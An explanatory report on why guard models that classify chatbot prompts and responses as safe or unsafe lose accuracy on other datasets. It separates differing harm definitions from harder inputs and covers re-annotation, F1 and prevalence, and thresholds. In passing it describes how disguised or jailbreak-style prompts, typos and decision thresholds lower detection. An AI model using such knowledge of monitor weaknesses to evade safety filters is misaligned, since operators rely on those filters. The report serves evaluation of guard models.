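# Why guard models lose accuracy on other safety datasets: different definitions of harm or harder inputs

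## What does a guard model lose on another dataset, and what could explain it?

A guard model is a classifier that marks prompts to a language model, or the model's responses, as safe or unsafe. It works as a filter alongside a chatbot or an agent and never answers the user itself. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard should stop a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safety training) before the main model reads it. An output guard should catch a harmful answer, even when the request looked innocent.

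Guard models learn what counts as harmful from labelled examples. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built the guard model WildGuard by further training Mistral-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, on some 87,000 examples. Each example contains a prompt, often a response, and labels for up to three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. GPT-4 assigned or checked most of the labels, and in an audit of 500 items it agreed with human annotators on prompt harm 92% of the time. WildGuard's input template doesn't define harm, so the model's standard for harm comes from the training labels, which in turn depend on guidelines, the written rules annotators use to decide what is harmful.

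Researchers test a guard model by comparing its verdicts with the labels in a test set. Accuracy is the share of items on which the two agree. Precision is the share of flagged items that the dataset labels unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P+R), which is high only when both are high. All four measures treat the dataset's labels as correct, so an "error" means only that the model's verdict differs from the annotators' label.

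Accuracy can mislead when harmful texts are rare. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that 7.1% of about 10,000 real chatbot queries were toxic. A filter that passed every query would be 92.9% accurate on this data, but its F1 would be zero because it would catch no toxic queries. But F1 also depends on prevalence, the share of items in a dataset labeled unsafe. If a model has the same error rate on safe and unsafe texts, its accuracy stays the same at any prevalence, but its F1 drops as unsafe texts become rarer.

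### The loss in one model

WildGuard-7B's source dataset, which supplied its training texts and guidelines, is WildGuardMix. It includes WildGuardTest, a human-labelled test set that Rao and colleagues built alongside the training data. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives the model's F1 for prompts on WildGuardTest and on three target datasets. The model scores 88.9 on WildGuardTest, but only 70.8 on ToxicChat (18 points lower) and 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation (17 points lower), a set of web and machine-written texts. On Aegis, a set of prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, it scores 89.4, slightly higher than on WildGuardTest.

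Differences in the share of unsafe items may explain part of this pattern. In the test data that Rao and colleagues used, 13% of ToxicChat prompts are unsafe, as are 31% of OpenAI Moderation texts, just under half of WildGuardTest and 65% of Aegis. The four F1 scores rise in the same order. Prevalence probably does not explain the whole pattern, because accuracy falls as well. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for WildGuard on samples of 450 WildGuard items and 270 ToxicChat items. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.66, and F1 from 0.82 to 0.53. The samples are small and their own system judges responses, so the scores are not comparable with the Qwen Team's, but a 21-point fall in accuracy is hard to attribute to the choice of metric.

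The target texts are also not equally hard for every guard model. In the Qwen Team's table, Google's ShieldGemma-9B scores 82.1 on OpenAI Moderation, ten points above WildGuard-7B, but 54.2 on WildGuardTest, almost 35 points below WildGuard-7B. If the OpenAI Moderation texts were merely difficult, ShieldGemma-9B should struggle with them too. Each model fits some datasets better than others, and we can't tell from the scores whether that is because of the labels or the texts.

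In this report, the definition effect is the part of the accuracy loss that arises because the source and target guidelines label the same text differently. The input effect is the part that remains when texts from both datasets are judged by the same guidelines. Both effects are plausible on general grounds. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, lists labelling policy, phrasing and distribution among the properties that moderation datasets take from their source.

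Researchers have offered both explanations for similar results. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model separately on each of six older toxicity datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The best of the six had an F1 of 51.6, compared with 72.1 after training on ToxicChat itself, and they attributed the gap to a difference in domain, meaning the texts. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, a widely used scorer of toxic online comments. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on every comparable category of OpenAI's own test set, while Perspective scored higher on four of the five labels in a set of comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. They took this as a lesson about aligning taxonomies, meaning the definitions of harm. In both experiments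 the texts and the labels changed together, so either explanation could be right, or both.

### Six datasets

The table lists the datasets that come up most often in this research. The descriptions of Aegis, BeaverTails and HarmBench come from Rao and colleagues, and the unsafe shares are for the test data they used.

| Dataset | Source of the texts | What counts as harmful | What carries the label | Unsafe share |
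|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Mostly synthetic prompts, plain or disguised as jailbreaks; some user logs and older annotator-written prompts | Privacy breaches, misinformation, harmful language, malicious uses, and anything harmful "by common sense" | Prompt and response, separately | Just under half of test prompts |
| ToxicChat | Queries to the public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, March–April 2023 | Toxic content, under a definition from earlier work on offensive language; jailbreaks that seek it | Prompt | 13% |
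| OpenAI Moderation | Web pages from Common Crawl and model-generated text | Sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, above a set severity | Single text | 31% |
| Aegis | Prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection | 13 categories, among them weapons, drugs, criminal planning and profanity, plus "Needs Caution" | Prompt, in the version used for testing | 65% |
| BeaverTails | Prompts meant to provoke harm, with answers from the model Alpaca-7B | 14 categories, among them controversial politics and non-violent unethical behaviour | Prompt with its response | 57% |
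| HarmBench | Prompts for testing whether models resist jailbreaks | Requests for harmful behaviour, including copyright violations | Prompt; response in a separate set | All prompts |

ToxicChat's 13% is higher than the 7.1% in the full dataset because Rao and colleagues tested only on the queries that people had labelled. These excluded many almost certainly harmless queries that Lin and colleagues had screened out with Perspective. HarmBench has no safe prompts, so false alarms are impossible and WildGuard's F1 of 98.9 there depends only on recall.

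### How definitions differ

The most obvious difference between the datasets is which harms they cover. The WildGuard guidelines count requests for copyrighted text or for help with fraud as harmful. Neither has its own category among OpenAI's five, so a guard model that correctly flags such a request under the definition it was trained on may be given a false positive on OpenAI Moderation. The Qwen Team plotted precision and recall for several models and judged WildGuard-7B a good match for Aegis but too restrictive on OpenAI Moderation. A narrower definition of harm in OpenAI Moderation would produce that result, but the model might also over-flag because the web text is unfamiliar.

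Datasets can also disagree about what makes a prompt harmful. The Qwen Team's policy lists an explicit attempt to override a model's instructions as a category of harm in itself. Rao and colleagues told their annotators to judge the core request regardless of how it was framed, so a harmless question inside an elaborate role-play counts as safe.

Datasets also differ in how severe content must be to count as harmful. Markov and colleagues grade their categories by severity. They flag threats but not neutral depictions of violence, and they put extremely graphic violence in a separate class. They also do not flag sex education or hate speech that someone quotes in order to comment on it. Aegis labels doubtful cases "Needs Caution", and its makers trained two guard models, a defensive version that treats these cases as harmful and a permissive version that treats them as benign. In tests by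 Rao and colleagues, the permissive version scores higher on OpenAI Moderation (74.7 against 67.5), and the defensive version scores higher on WildGuardTest (78.5 against 71.5). The Qwen Team gave borderline content a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe or as safe.

The last difference is what the annotators judge. In one worked example from the WildGuard guidelines, a user asks how to make their parents believe they are eating while they starve themselves, and the model declines and recommends a medical professional. Annotators should mark the prompt harmful and the response not harmful. BeaverTails has no separate label for the prompt, so the same exchange can be labeled safe there. A researcher who scored a prompt classifier against that label would count "harmful" as an error, even though the label does not rate the prompt on its own.

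The Qwen Team observed that datasets disagree more about prompts than about responses. They guess that some dataset builders let borderline prompts through, trusting the model to answer safely, while others want to block them before the model responds. They did not test this explanation.

Annotators can disagree even when they follow the same guidelines. Three annotators labelled each WildGuardTest item under one set of rules, and their Fleiss' kappa on prompt harm was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some conflicts between two datasets will therefore come from ordinary human variation or label noise (labels that are wrong by the dataset's own guidelines) rather than from different policies.

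### How inputs differ

Real users write differently from the people who create test sets. Lin and colleagues point out that people on social media state their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and friendly wording can hide the toxicity in those requests. Most of WildGuard's training prompts are synthetic, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that these may not match natural human inputs. When they left out 1,888 prompts from user logs, about 2% of the training set, F1 on ToxicChat fell from 70.8 to 60.5. The drop seems to come from the change in inputs, but a different definition of harm could also explain it, because OpenAI's moderation service had labeled those prompts and its rules differ from WildGuard's.

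WildGuard's high score on Aegis has a similar explanation. Its training data include 3,099 prompts from Aegis's training set, so Aegis is not really a new dataset for the model. When Rao and colleagues removed all 9,491 of the older annotator-written prompts from the training data, F1 on Aegis fell from 89.4 to 79.4. GPT-4 had relabelled those prompts, so the ten points probably reflect familiarity with the texts more than familiarity with Aegis's labelling rules.

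Disguising a prompt with indirect wording can greatly lower a guard model's score, even within a single dataset. Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, has an F1 of 85.6 on the plain prompts in WildGuardTest and 46.1 on the disguised ones. WildGuard, which was trained on disguised prompts, drops only from 91.7 to 85.5. The same guidelines cover both kinds of prompt, so different definitions of harm are unlikely to explain either drop.

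Surface features of the text can also lower accuracy. Markov and colleagues found their classifier weak on typos and on disguised spellings such as "D3ath", and slang absent from the training data poses a similar problem. An earlier version gave high hate scores to texts with a "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. They also note that texts in OpenAI's production traffic are usually much longer than those in public datasets and often contain worked examples for the model to follow. They suspect this is one reason classifiers trained on public data did poorly on that traffic.

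Translating a test set comes closest to changing only the inputs. When the Qwen Team translated test sets into Chinese, WildGuard-7B's score fell from 88.9 to 82.0 on WildGuardTest and from 70.8 to 65.6 on ToxicChat. The definitions of harm stayed the same, provided the translations kept whatever made each prompt harmful.

### Why the cause matters

If a guard model loses accuracy because the two datasets define harm differently, the remedy is a different policy or a mapping between the two sets of labels. For example, an evaluator can leave copyright requests out of the score when the target guidelines don't cover them. Suleymanov and colleagues describe a health start-up that wants to allow general wellness explanations but refuse diagnostic prescriptions. A guard model trained to block all critical medical queries may keep blocking the wellness advice until someone retrains it, even if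 it interprets the text correctly. Some newer guard models, including several tested by Artificial Analysis, accept a written policy with each request, so an operator can at least try a new definition by editing the policy.

If the inputs cause the loss, the remedy is better training data or a better model. Rewriting the policy will do little for a classifier that cannot detect a harmful request inside a role-play. Confusing the two causes can also make a model worse. Markov and colleagues warn that public datasets differ from a developer's own in both taxonomy and texts, and that adding them to the training set can hurt performance once the developer has enough properly labelled data. A developer who attributed WildGuard's loss on ToxicChat to unfamiliar wording, and trained the model on ToxicChat's queries with their original labels, could teach it two conflicting rules for the same request.

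## How can the loss be divided into two parts?

Whenever a guard model moves to another dataset, the texts and guidelines both change, which makes their effects hard to separate. Hate-speech research has the same problem. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) trained classifiers on one hate-speech dataset and tested them on others, where they lost up to 54 points of macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts). They do not attribute the loss to the datasets' different definitions of hate alone, because language, sampling and annotation practice also change.

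A researcher can label every text in both datasets twice, once under each dataset's guidelines. This gives four accuracies, one for each combination of texts and guidelines. Comparing them in pairs can separate the loss due to different definitions of harm from the loss due to harder inputs.

### The four accuracies

In the table, the capital letter in brackets stands for the texts (S for source, T for target), and the small letter stands for the guidelines used to label them. The percentages are invented for illustration. Within each row, the model's verdicts stay the same and only the labels change.

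| | Labels under source guidelines | Labels under target guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Source texts | A(S,s) = 90% | A(S,t) = 85% |
| Target texts | A(T,s) = 80% | A(T,t) = 72% |

A(S,s) and A(T,t) need only the labels that come with the two datasets. The other two accuracies need re-annotation, in which someone labels the target texts by the source guidelines or the source texts by the target guidelines.

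The total loss is A(S,s) − A(T,t), or 18 points. Subtracting A(T,s) and adding it back changes nothing, so:

Total loss = [A(S,s) − A(T,s)] + [A(T,s) − A(T,t)]

The input effect, A(S,s) − A(T,s), compares source texts with target texts under the same guidelines. Here it is 90 − 80 = 10 points. The definition effect, A(T,s) − A(T,t), compares two sets of labels on the same target texts. Here it is 80 − 72 = 8 points.

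The two parts always add up to the total loss, even if the new labels are poor. If label noise in the re-annotation lowered A(T,s) from 80% to 78%, two points would move from the definition effect to the input effect, and checking the sum would not detect the error.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a performance loss with the same kind of cancelling sum, but estimates the missing terms statistically, without new labels. This method needs inputs that both datasets have in common, whereas re-annotation works even when the target texts look nothing like the source texts, because annotators can still apply the source guidelines to them.

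### Counting the definition effect

When every label is either safe or unsafe, the definition effect is a count of disputed items, meaning those that the two sets of guidelines label differently. Two of the hate-speech definitions that Paschalides and colleagues compare would produce disputed items. One covers hostile language aimed at someone for any innate characteristic, while the other excludes attacks on people solely for being white, male or heterosexual.

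Let d be the disagreement rate, the share of target items in dispute. Let a be the share of disputed items on which the model's verdict matches the source label, and let c be the model's accuracy on the agreed items. Switching guidelines changes nothing on agreed items, so they contribute (1 − d)c to both accuracies. On a disputed item one label is "safe" and the other "unsafe", so the model's verdict matches exactly one of them. Therefore:

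A(T,s) = (1 − d)c + da

A(T,t) = (1 − d)c + d(1 − a)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c altogether:

Definition effect = da − d(1 − a) = d(2a − 1)

Suppose the target dataset in the example has 1,000 items, of which 140 are disputed. The model's output matches the source label on 110 of them and the target label on 30.

| Target items | Number | Correct under source guidelines | Correct under target guidelines |
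|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 860 | 690 | 690 |
| Disputed, model follows source label | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Disputed, model follows target label | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 720 |

Here d is 0.14 and a is 110/140, or about 0.786. The formula gives 0.14 × 0.571 = 0.08, which matches the 8 points from the table of accuracies.

Changing the guidelines causes a net loss of 80 correct verdicts, or 8 points of accuracy. The model makes 280 errors under the target guidelines, and 110 of those verdicts would be correct under the source guidelines. But the change also makes 30 wrong verdicts correct. Counting only the 110 errors would overstate the loss as 11 points.

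Since a can't be greater than 1, the definition effect can't be greater than d. A researcher can therefore rule out some explanations from the disagreement rate alone. With 14% of items in dispute, definitions explain at most 14 of the 18 points, and at least 4 must come from the inputs.

Suleymanov and colleagues measured a 21-point fall in WildGuard's accuracy on ToxicChat. For definitions to explain all of it, WildGuard's guidelines and ToxicChat's would have to give different labels to at least 21% of the ToxicChat items, even if WildGuard's output matched the label from its own guidelines on every disputed item. If it matched on 79% of them, as in the example, the guidelines would have to differ on about 37% of the ToxicChat items.

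The definition effect is negative when a is below one half, meaning that the model's verdicts fit the target guidelines better than the guidelines it was trained on. If the model in the example followed the source label on only 50 disputed items and the target label on 90, the definition effect would be −4 points. With the total loss still at 18 points, the input effect would be 22 points.

A model may not learn its own dataset's rules. *DefVerify* (2024), a study of whether hate-speech models reflect the definitions behind their training data, reports that models did much worse on diagnostic tests of particular aspects of hate speech than on each dataset's ordinary test set, because they had learned the data but not the intended aspects. So *a* has to be measured, and assuming that it is close to 1 will probably lead a researcher to overestimate the definition effect.

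With more than two labels, the model's verdict on a disputed item may match neither of the conflicting labels. If b is the share of disputed items on which the model matches the target label, the definition effect becomes d(a − b), which still can't exceed d. Many researchers first merge the labels into two, which is itself a choice of definition. HateXplain, for example, sorts posts into hate speech, offensive and normal. Paschalides and colleagues count the offensive posts as non-hate, which makes 31% of the test posts hateful. Counting them as hate would raise the share to 59% and change which items are disputed between HateXplain and any other dataset.

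Both effects are also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 target items, the 8-point definition effect has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.3 points. The margin for the 10-point input effect is about ±3.1 points if the source test set also has 1,000 items. The definition effect is more precise because it compares two sets of labels on the same texts, so items whose labels agree cancel exactly. With 270 target items, the size of the ToxicChat sample that Suleymanov and colleagues used, the margin for the definition effect would grow to about ±4.4 points.

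### The split depends on the order

The calculation so far changes the texts first and the guidelines afterwards. A researcher could equally change the guidelines first, using A(S,t), the accuracy on source texts under target guidelines:

Total loss = [A(S,s) − A(S,t)] + [A(S,t) − A(T,t)]

Calculated this way, the definition effect is 90 − 85 = 5 points and the input effect is 85 − 72 = 13 points. The total is still 18 points, but the share due to definitions drops from 44% to 28%.

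Both routes are valid. Changing the guidelines lowers accuracy by 8 points on the target texts but only 5 on the source texts, perhaps because more of the target texts get different labels under the two sets of guidelines. If the model's answer matches the source label on 79% of such texts in both datasets, they make up 14% of the target texts and just under 9% of the source texts. A target dataset full of quoted slurs could produce this gap if only one set of guidelines counted quotations as harmful.

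Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates. Two populations may have different death rates both because their age mix differs and because people of the same age die at different rates. In 1955, the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published two ways of handling this (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). One reports the interaction as a separate component. In the example, that would mean 10 points for changing only the texts, 5 for changing only the guidelines, and 3 more that appear only when both change. The other uses two components and weights each difference by the simple average of the two populations.

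Averaging the two routes gives an input effect of (10 + 13)/2 = 11.5 points and a definition effect of (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 points, which assigns half of the 3-point interaction to each cause. These averages are the causes' Shapley values. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a joint gain among players by giving each player the average of what they add over every order in which the players could join.

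*A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties, and only this method of division has all four. The contributions add up to the total, the order of the factors doesn't matter, and a factor that never changes the outcome receives zero. The method is also linear, so averaging the contributions over several guard models gives the same result as dividing their average loss.

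Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, used the Shapley value to explain why machine-learning models lose accuracy. In one case, they trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from each of five hospitals and tested each classifier at the other four. They divided each change in accuracy between differences in the images and differences in how images relate to labels, which is close to the division between inputs and definitions of harm. They attributed most of the loss to the images.

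Audoly and colleagues warn that reading contributions as proportions can mislead when some are negative, and this applies to all of these methods. In the variant above with a definition effect of −4 points, the inputs would account for 122% of the loss.

The choice of route should depend on the question. An operator who already has to filter the target texts wants to know how much of the loss on those texts comes from the difference in guidelines. Changing the texts first gives that figure, 8 points, and needs only one round of re-annotation. The average of the two routes is a fairer general comparison of the two causes, but it needs a second round, on the source texts.

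### Why F1 misleads

Much of the evidence on guard models is reported as F1 scores. The four-way table still works if each cell holds an F1 score, but the formula d(2a − 1) does not, because F1 isn't an average over individual items. Cai and colleagues exclude F1 from the direct use of their method for the same reason.

Prevalence causes a second problem for F1, and its size can be calculated. With recall r, false-positive rate f (the share of safe texts that the model flags) and prevalence p, the true positives are rp, the false positives f(1 − p) and the missed unsafe texts (1 − r)p, all as shares of the dataset. Substituting these into the definition of F1 gives:

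F1 = 2rp / [rp + f(1 − p) + p]

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) contains an equivalent formula. The table applies it to a guard model with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, on two datasets of 10,000 texts.

| | 50% unsafe | 7% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts | 5,000 | 700 |
| Caught | 4,000 | 560 |
| False alarms | 250 | 465 |
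| Precision | 94.1% | 54.6% |
| F1 | 0.865 | 0.649 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 94.0% |
| Macro recall | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The model's accuracy on unsafe texts is the same in both datasets, as is its accuracy on safe texts, but its F1 falls by almost 22 points. The second dataset has fewer unsafe texts and more safe ones, so the model correctly flags far fewer texts and wrongly flags nearly twice as many. Anyone comparing the two F1 scores could mistake the gap for a large effect of different harm definitions or harder inputs.

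Even a useless filter that flags everything gets very different F1 scores on different datasets. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, gives this filter's F1 as 2p/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of records that are unsafe. On R-Judge, a benchmark in which 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the filter scores 0.690, higher than the scores of five real models in the audit. By the same formula, it would score 0.79 on the Aegis test data and 0.23 on the ToxicChat data, because far more of the Aegis prompts are unsafe.

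### Holding prevalence fixed

Accuracy also depends on prevalence. In the table above, it rises from 87.5% to 94.0% because the second dataset has more safe texts, which the model classifies more accurately than unsafe ones. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that macro recall, the average of the model's recall on each class, does not depend on prevalence in this way. It equals the accuracy the model would have if every class made up the same share of the data. Opitz calls this reweighting prevalence calibration.

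The correction can greatly change the input effect. Suppose that half of the source texts are unsafe, and that the model catches 85% of those and passes 95% of the safe ones, for an accuracy of 90%. Of the 1,000 target texts, 200 are unsafe under the source guidelines. The model catches 120 of them and passes 680 of the 800 safe texts, for an accuracy of 80%. Weighting safe and unsafe texts equally, as in the source set, lowers the target accuracy to 72.5% and raises the input effect from 10 points to 17.5. The uncorrected effect is smaller because 80% of the target texts are safe, and the model is more accurate on safe texts.

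Re-annotation changes prevalence, since narrower guidelines move some texts from unsafe to safe. That shift is part of the definition effect, and rebalancing the classes again after the labels change would wrongly remove it. It is cleaner to set each item's weight once, from its source label, and keep that weight when the target label replaces the source label. The formula d(2a − 1) then still holds, with d and a as weighted shares.

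Whether a difference in prevalence should count as part of the input effect depends partly on how the data arose. Zhang and colleagues describe a simple case in which the same loss can be attributed entirely to the inputs or entirely to the labels, depending on which determines the other. ToxicChat's queries existed before anyone labelled them, so its low prevalence reflects what users typed. Dataset builders who set out to write a certain number of harmful prompts choose the prevalence before any text exists. Reporting the effect of prevalence separately avoids having to decide whether it belongs to the input effect. In the example, the separate figures are 17.5 points for the texts at equal prevalence and −7.5 points for the change in prevalence.

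### Holding the threshold fixed

Many guard models give each text a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the filter flags a text. This cut-off, the decision threshold, can matter as much as the choice of model. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets a guard model's threshold by the share of conversations it flags in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On the same group of external test sets, the same guard caught on average 5% of the harmful texts when that share was 0.1%, 44% when it was 1%, and 65% when it was 10%.

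The usual threshold of 0.5 suits some guard models better than others. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, ShieldGemma-9B and Llama Guard 3 had their highest F1 scores at thresholds around 0.1. The threshold made almost no difference for Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model used as a guard without special training. Two guard models can therefore show different losses on a target dataset merely because both are tested at 0.5.

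A researcher should choose the threshold on source data separate from the test items and use the same value for all four accuracies, so that changes in the threshold don't affect the comparison. Retuning it on the target labels would adapt the model to the target guidelines, and the measured loss would be smaller than the loss an operator would see after installing the filter.

The definition effect also depends on the threshold. Suppose the target guidelines are broader, so that all 140 disputed items in the example are safe under the source guidelines and unsafe under the target guidelines. At the original threshold, the model passes 110 of them and flags 30. If a lower threshold led it to flag 60 more, its output would match the source label on 50 items and the target label on 90. The definition effect would then fall from 8 points to −4, even though neither set of guidelines had changed.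 A published definition effect is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

Retuning the threshold is still useful as a separate test of the input effect. The new threshold is chosen on target texts labeled under the source guidelines. If it recovers most of the accuracy lost to the input effect, the model can still rank harmful texts above harmless ones, and its scores have only shifted up or down. If it recovers little, the model is confusing the two kinds of text.

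### What "harder" means

The input effect shows only that one model does worse on the target texts under the source guidelines. It does not show how hard the texts are in general, because a text may be hard for one model and easy for another. Some datasets are designed to be hard for particular models. For example, annotators wrote the texts in Dynamic, another of the hate-speech datasets that Paschalides and colleagues use, to fool particular classifiers over four rounds.

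The input effect also includes accuracy lost because the style or topic is unfamiliar. A harmful request hidden in a long role-play may be difficult to classify even for a guard model that has seen thousands of role-plays. A model trained only on chatbot prompts, however, may misclassify a web page paragraph that is clear to a human reader.

Cai and colleagues separate these two cases. One part of their sum measures the loss from a larger share of difficult examples similar to those in the training data, and another measures the loss on examples that were rare or absent in training. They tested this on a model that uses census data to predict whether a person has a job. After training only on people aged 25 or under, the model did much worse on the general population. By their method, 17.2 points of the loss came from rare or unseen examples and 0.2 from familiar but difficult ones. When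 young people were merely over-represented in the training data, the figures were 5.2 and 2.0.

The remedies also differed. In the milder case, reweighting the existing training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. In the extreme case, the model needed new examples from older people, which raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. A guard model developer can similarly give more weight to difficult prompts already in the training set or collect new kinds of text. But Cai and colleagues caution that the boundary between the two parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

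Agreement between annotators can partly show whether the target texts are harder or only unfamiliar to the model. If annotators who follow the source guidelines agree with each other as often on the target texts as on the source texts, the target texts are probably no harder for people, and the model's errors are more likely to come from unfamiliarity. A more direct test is to label the target texts under the source guidelines, train the model on some of them, and test it on the others. Any loss that this training removes came from a gap in the original training data, and the remaining loss is more likely to reflect real difficulty.

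Some target texts also fall outside the source guidelines. WildGuard's guidelines cover requests and responses, but a web page from OpenAI Moderation is neither, so annotators who re-label it under those guidelines have to decide how the rules extend to web pages. The value of A(T,s) depends on how strictly they read the rules, and so does the division of the loss between the input effect and the definition effect.

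## What does re-annotating the target data under the source guidelines show?

Re-annotating the target data makes it possible to measure A(T,s), the guard model's accuracy on target texts under the source guidelines. Subtraction then gives the definition effect and the input effect. Two relabelling projects from 2026 come close to this design, but neither isolates the definition effect. One reviewed only the labels that differed from its own classifier's predictions, and the other reported no scores under the old labels.

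### The procedure

To study WildGuard's loss of accuracy on ToxicChat, for example, a researcher runs the model once on the ToxicChat queries, saves its predictions, and then works through five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of the queries, whether or not WildGuard's verdict matched the ToxicChat label. Some verdicts that are correct under ToxicChat's guidelines are wrong under WildGuard's, and a sample of errors can't contain them.
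2. Hide the ToxicChat label and WildGuard's verdict from the annotators. Someone who has seen a verdict may look for reasons to agree with it.
3. Ask three annotators to label each query independently by the WildGuard guidelines, and take the majority label. Mix in some WildGuardTest prompts without marking them. If the new labels for these often differ from the published ones, the annotators are not applying the guidelines as the original team did.
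4. Ask the annotators to label part of the sample again, this time by ToxicChat's own guidelines. The share of these labels that differ from the published ones is an estimate of the label noise in ToxicChat.
5. Compare WildGuard's saved verdicts with the new source labels. This gives A(T,s), the disagreement rate d, and a, the share of disputed items on which WildGuard's verdict matches the source label.

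Annotators also need a way to mark texts that the source guidelines don't cover. The researcher can then calculate A(T,s) with those texts counted once as safe and once as unsafe. If the two results are far apart, the split depends more on how annotators apply the guidelines to those texts than on the guard model.

### Sampling error

The definition effect is the average of a score given to each target item, and its margin of error comes from the same scores. An item scores +1 if the model's verdict is correct only under the source guidelines, −1 if it is correct only under the target guidelines, and 0 otherwise. In the 1,000-item example, 110 items score +1, 30 score −1 and 860 score 0, so the definition effect is 80/1,000 = 0.08.

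The average squared score equals the disagreement rate, 140/1,000 = 0.14. The variance is therefore 0.14 − 0.08² = 0.1336, and the standard error is √(0.1336/1,000) = 0.0116. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.023, so the 95% interval is 8 ± 2.3 points, or 5.7 to 10.3.

Treating A(T,s) and A(T,t) as if they came from two separate samples would wrongly widen the margin to ±3.7 points. With the correct formula, the margin is about ±4.5 points for 250 annotated texts and about ±1.1 for 4,000. Distinguishing a definition effect of only two or three points from zero requires several thousand annotated texts.

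Sampling the model's errors more heavily than its correct verdicts would reduce the number of annotations needed. In the example, 110 of the model's 280 errors are disputed items, compared with only 30 of its 720 correct verdicts. The researcher could re-annotate all 280 errors and a random 280 of the correct verdicts, counting each disputed item in the second group about 2.6 times (720/280). This takes 560 annotations instead of 1,000 and widens the margin of error only to about ±2.6 points. Reviewing only the errors would take even fewer annotations, but it would leave the 3-point overestimate, which a larger sample would not remove.

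### Label noise

Wrong labels can enter the calculation in two places. The first is the published target labels. If some of them are wrong by the target's own guidelines, simply comparing them with the new labels made under the source guidelines counts those mistakes as differences in the definition of harm.

Step 4 separates the effect of the guidelines from label noise. Suppose the model's accuracy is 72% under the published target labels, 74% under fresh labels made under the target guidelines, and 80% under the source guidelines. Then 6 of the 8 points come from the guidelines and 2 from label noise. But if the fresh target labels differ from the published ones on 5% of items, re-labelling 300 items gives a noise estimate of 2 ± 2.5 points, which is compatible with no effect. Re-labelling all 1,000 narrows the margin to about ±1.4.

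Mistakes in the new source labels have the opposite effect. Suppose annotators mislabel a share e of the items at random, with no connection to the model's verdicts. Each mistake turns a correct verdict into an apparent error or an error into an apparently correct verdict. If the true accuracy is A, the measured accuracy is:

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = A − e(2A − 1)

If A is 80% and a single annotator is wrong 10% of the time, the measured accuracy drops to 74%. The definition effect then looks 6 points too small and the input effect 6 points too large. With three such annotators and a majority vote, the error rate drops to 2.8% and the bias to 1.7 points. This assumes the annotators make mistakes independently. On an ambiguous text, all three may misread the guidelines in the same way, in which case voting doesn't help.

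Annotators also agree less on some kinds of text than on others. Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label chatbot responses, most of them produced by jailbreaks, under the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. On average, all three gave the same label to 87.7% of the responses, but they agreed on only 64% of those produced by Puzzler, an attack that conveys a harmful request through indirect clues. A target dataset full of such texts would have noisier labels than the source dataset even with the same annotators and rules.

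Kappa alone can give the wrong impression of this noise. Annotators were unanimous on 92% of responses for an attack called DAN and 83% for AutoDAN, yet Fleiss' kappa was lower for DAN (0.53) than for AutoDAN (0.77). When nearly every item has the same label, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if annotators rarely differ. The DAN figures imply that one label made up roughly 94% of the annotators' answers. Researchers should therefore report raw agreement as well as kappa, especially for datasets with few unsafe texts.

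### The CourtGuard audit

Suleymanov and colleagues also used their own classifier, CourtGuard, to audit the labels of 1,785 items across eight safety benchmarks. In CourtGuard, one language-model agent argues that a chatbot's response breaks a safety policy, a second defends the response, and a third gives the verdict. The agents work from OpenAI's usage policies and a five-page summary of MLCommons's hazard standard. The audit thus applied a single rubric to datasets that had each defined harm differently.

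The audit began as an analysis of CourtGuard's errors. The team reviewed items where CourtGuard's verdict differed from the benchmark's label, and changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. The items were not a random sample, and the auditors were not blind, because they saw CourtGuard's argument for its verdict.

Re-annotation changed 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails (22 of 150) and 14.44% in ToxicChat (39 of 270). The paper gives no rates for the other benchmarks, but the scores before and after the audit show that at least 96 labels changed overall, or 5% of the total, including at least 6% of those in HarmBench and almost 3% in the WildGuard sample. No guard's score changed on XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound alarming with harmful ones.

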